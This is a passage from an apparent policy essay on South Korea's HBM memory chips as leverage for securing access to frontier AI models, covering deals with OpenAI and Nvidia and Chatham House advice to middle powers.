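about as much as the whole of Stargate UAE. Unlike a cut-off at one site, moving work elsewhere would not solve the problem, because all sites would be short of new chips.

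The companies have already turned the shortage into sales and higher prices. *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* (Jie, 2026) reports that Samsung has sold all its HBM for 2027. SK hynix says customers want more than twice what it can supply and that its production through 2029 is effectively accounted for, including amounts still under negotiation. The research firm TrendForce expects the average price of HBM to rise by 121 per cent in 2027. Part of that increase comes from a move to newer, more expensive memory.

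On 1 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced agreements with the Samsung and SK groups after Sam Altman met South Korea's president and the groups' chairmen. Samsung and SK hynix planned to expand production, with a target of 900,000 wafers a month. A wafer is a disc of silicon that a factory cuts into many chips. Jie stresses that the figure was a production target, not a binding order.

South Korea's side of the exchange was less definite. OpenAI agreed with the science ministry to evaluate sites for data centres outside Seoul. It also agreed with SK Telecom and several Samsung companies to explore or assess other data centres. Samsung and SK would also look into using OpenAI's models in their own work, which made them potential customers. The announcement included no guarantee of access to future models.

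Kim Yong-beom, a presidential adviser, said OpenAI planned joint ventures with Samsung and SK hynix for two Korean data centres with an initial capacity of 20 megawatts, according to *Stargate Deepens Samsung-OpenAI Partnership*. Even if that means 20 megawatts each, the two would have only 4 per cent of the power planned for Stargate UAE. Kim also said that much of Stargate would be impossible without the two companies' memory chips. If that is right, Korea got little data-centre capacity in return for something OpenAI badly needed.

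At the end of that month, Nvidia offered much more computing power, saying it would supply more than 260,000 AI chips to the South Korean government and companies such as Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver. That is over seven times the 35,000 chips Washington approved for G42 three weeks later. Nvidia depends on Korean memory, so it had a strong reason to keep these customers happy. But they were paying for the chips, and as an American ally South Korea did not face the licensing delay that held up the UAE. The sale alone does not prove that the memory business helped South Korea obtain chips sooner, though it may have.

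Altman returned at the end of October 2026 and met about 50 Samsung executives and SK's chairman. TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung* reports that neither company announced a new memory deal. The visit shows that OpenAI needed memory from the Korean companies, but not that South Korea received better access to models.

South Korea had no protection in June, when its customers lost Fable 5 along with everyone else. Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, describe access to frontier models as "at the mercy of" Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government, and argue that this helps explain why countries consider training their own. South Korea is running a roughly $350 million contest among domestic developers. For the first round, the government rented about 3,000 H100-equivalents, less than a third of Mistral's cluster for Large 4.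 The government evidently does not think that selling memory is enough to secure the country's access.

To use memory chips as political leverage, the government would also have to tell private companies whom they may supply. A halt would cost Samsung and SK hynix sales during a boom and give customers a reason to help Micron expand. Kan and colleagues warn that even the country's AI ambitions may not suit the companies' shareholders. Washington could also respond, since both companies use American equipment. In 2025 it replaced their standing permission to bring such equipment into their factories in China with yearly approvals. South Korea could do great damage by stopping supply, but would find it hard to keep doing so for long.

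### Trading supplies for guaranteed access

Chatham House advises middle powers with special industrial strengths to trade them for access to advanced models or computing. It says a government should identify the parts of the AI supply chain where its companies are hard to replace, invest in only one or two of them, and have the power to block foreign takeovers. As a warning, it cites Google's 2014 purchase of the British company DeepMind for over $500 million. Chatham House says the government should then negotiate formal partnerships that guarantee long-term access in exchange for those strengths.

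This is better advice than telling a country to become indispensable by hosting. A maker of memory chips can offer next year's supply without shutting anything down, and a developer that wants the supply has a reason to keep its side of the deal. Offering more is also less likely to provoke Washington than threatening to withhold what a developer already has.

The South Korean agreements show that securing access would take promises from both OpenAI and the US government. A promise from OpenAI would give a customer some protection if the company ran short of computing power or wanted to raise prices. Only the US government could promise protection against another export order, and it might refuse to give up a power it considers necessary for national security. A narrower promise, such as several months' notice or an exemption for hospitals and power companies, would be easier to obtain and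 would have been useful in June.

Such a treaty would not be fully secure. Eden reports that Vernon thought investment treaties promised little and that governments could easily break them. A supplier could protect itself by delivering in stages and making each new supply contract depend on continued access. SK hynix has not yet signed firm contracts for everything it expects to sell through 2029, so South Korea may still have supply to offer.

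Chatham House also suggests that energy may give middle powers their greatest leverage, because it could be the main limit on AI by 2030. That would help countries that can connect a large site quickly. Cheap electricity alone would help much less, because developers care more about speed than price. Many countries can offer energy, though, whereas very few can make HBM.

For countries that want to host, timing matters more than the theory of the obsolescing bargain suggests. Chatham House advises them to use location, energy and market access as leverage when they align with a superpower, while it and its companies still want an agreement. Mexico's experience with car makers supports this. A host could make land and power for each new building conditional on reserved computing time, a local copy of a model, or a matching promise from Washington. It would have to ask for these terms before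 construction and again before the chips are replaced each time, while the developer still needs its approval. The developer may choose another country, but the host will at least learn what its site is worth before it commits the power.
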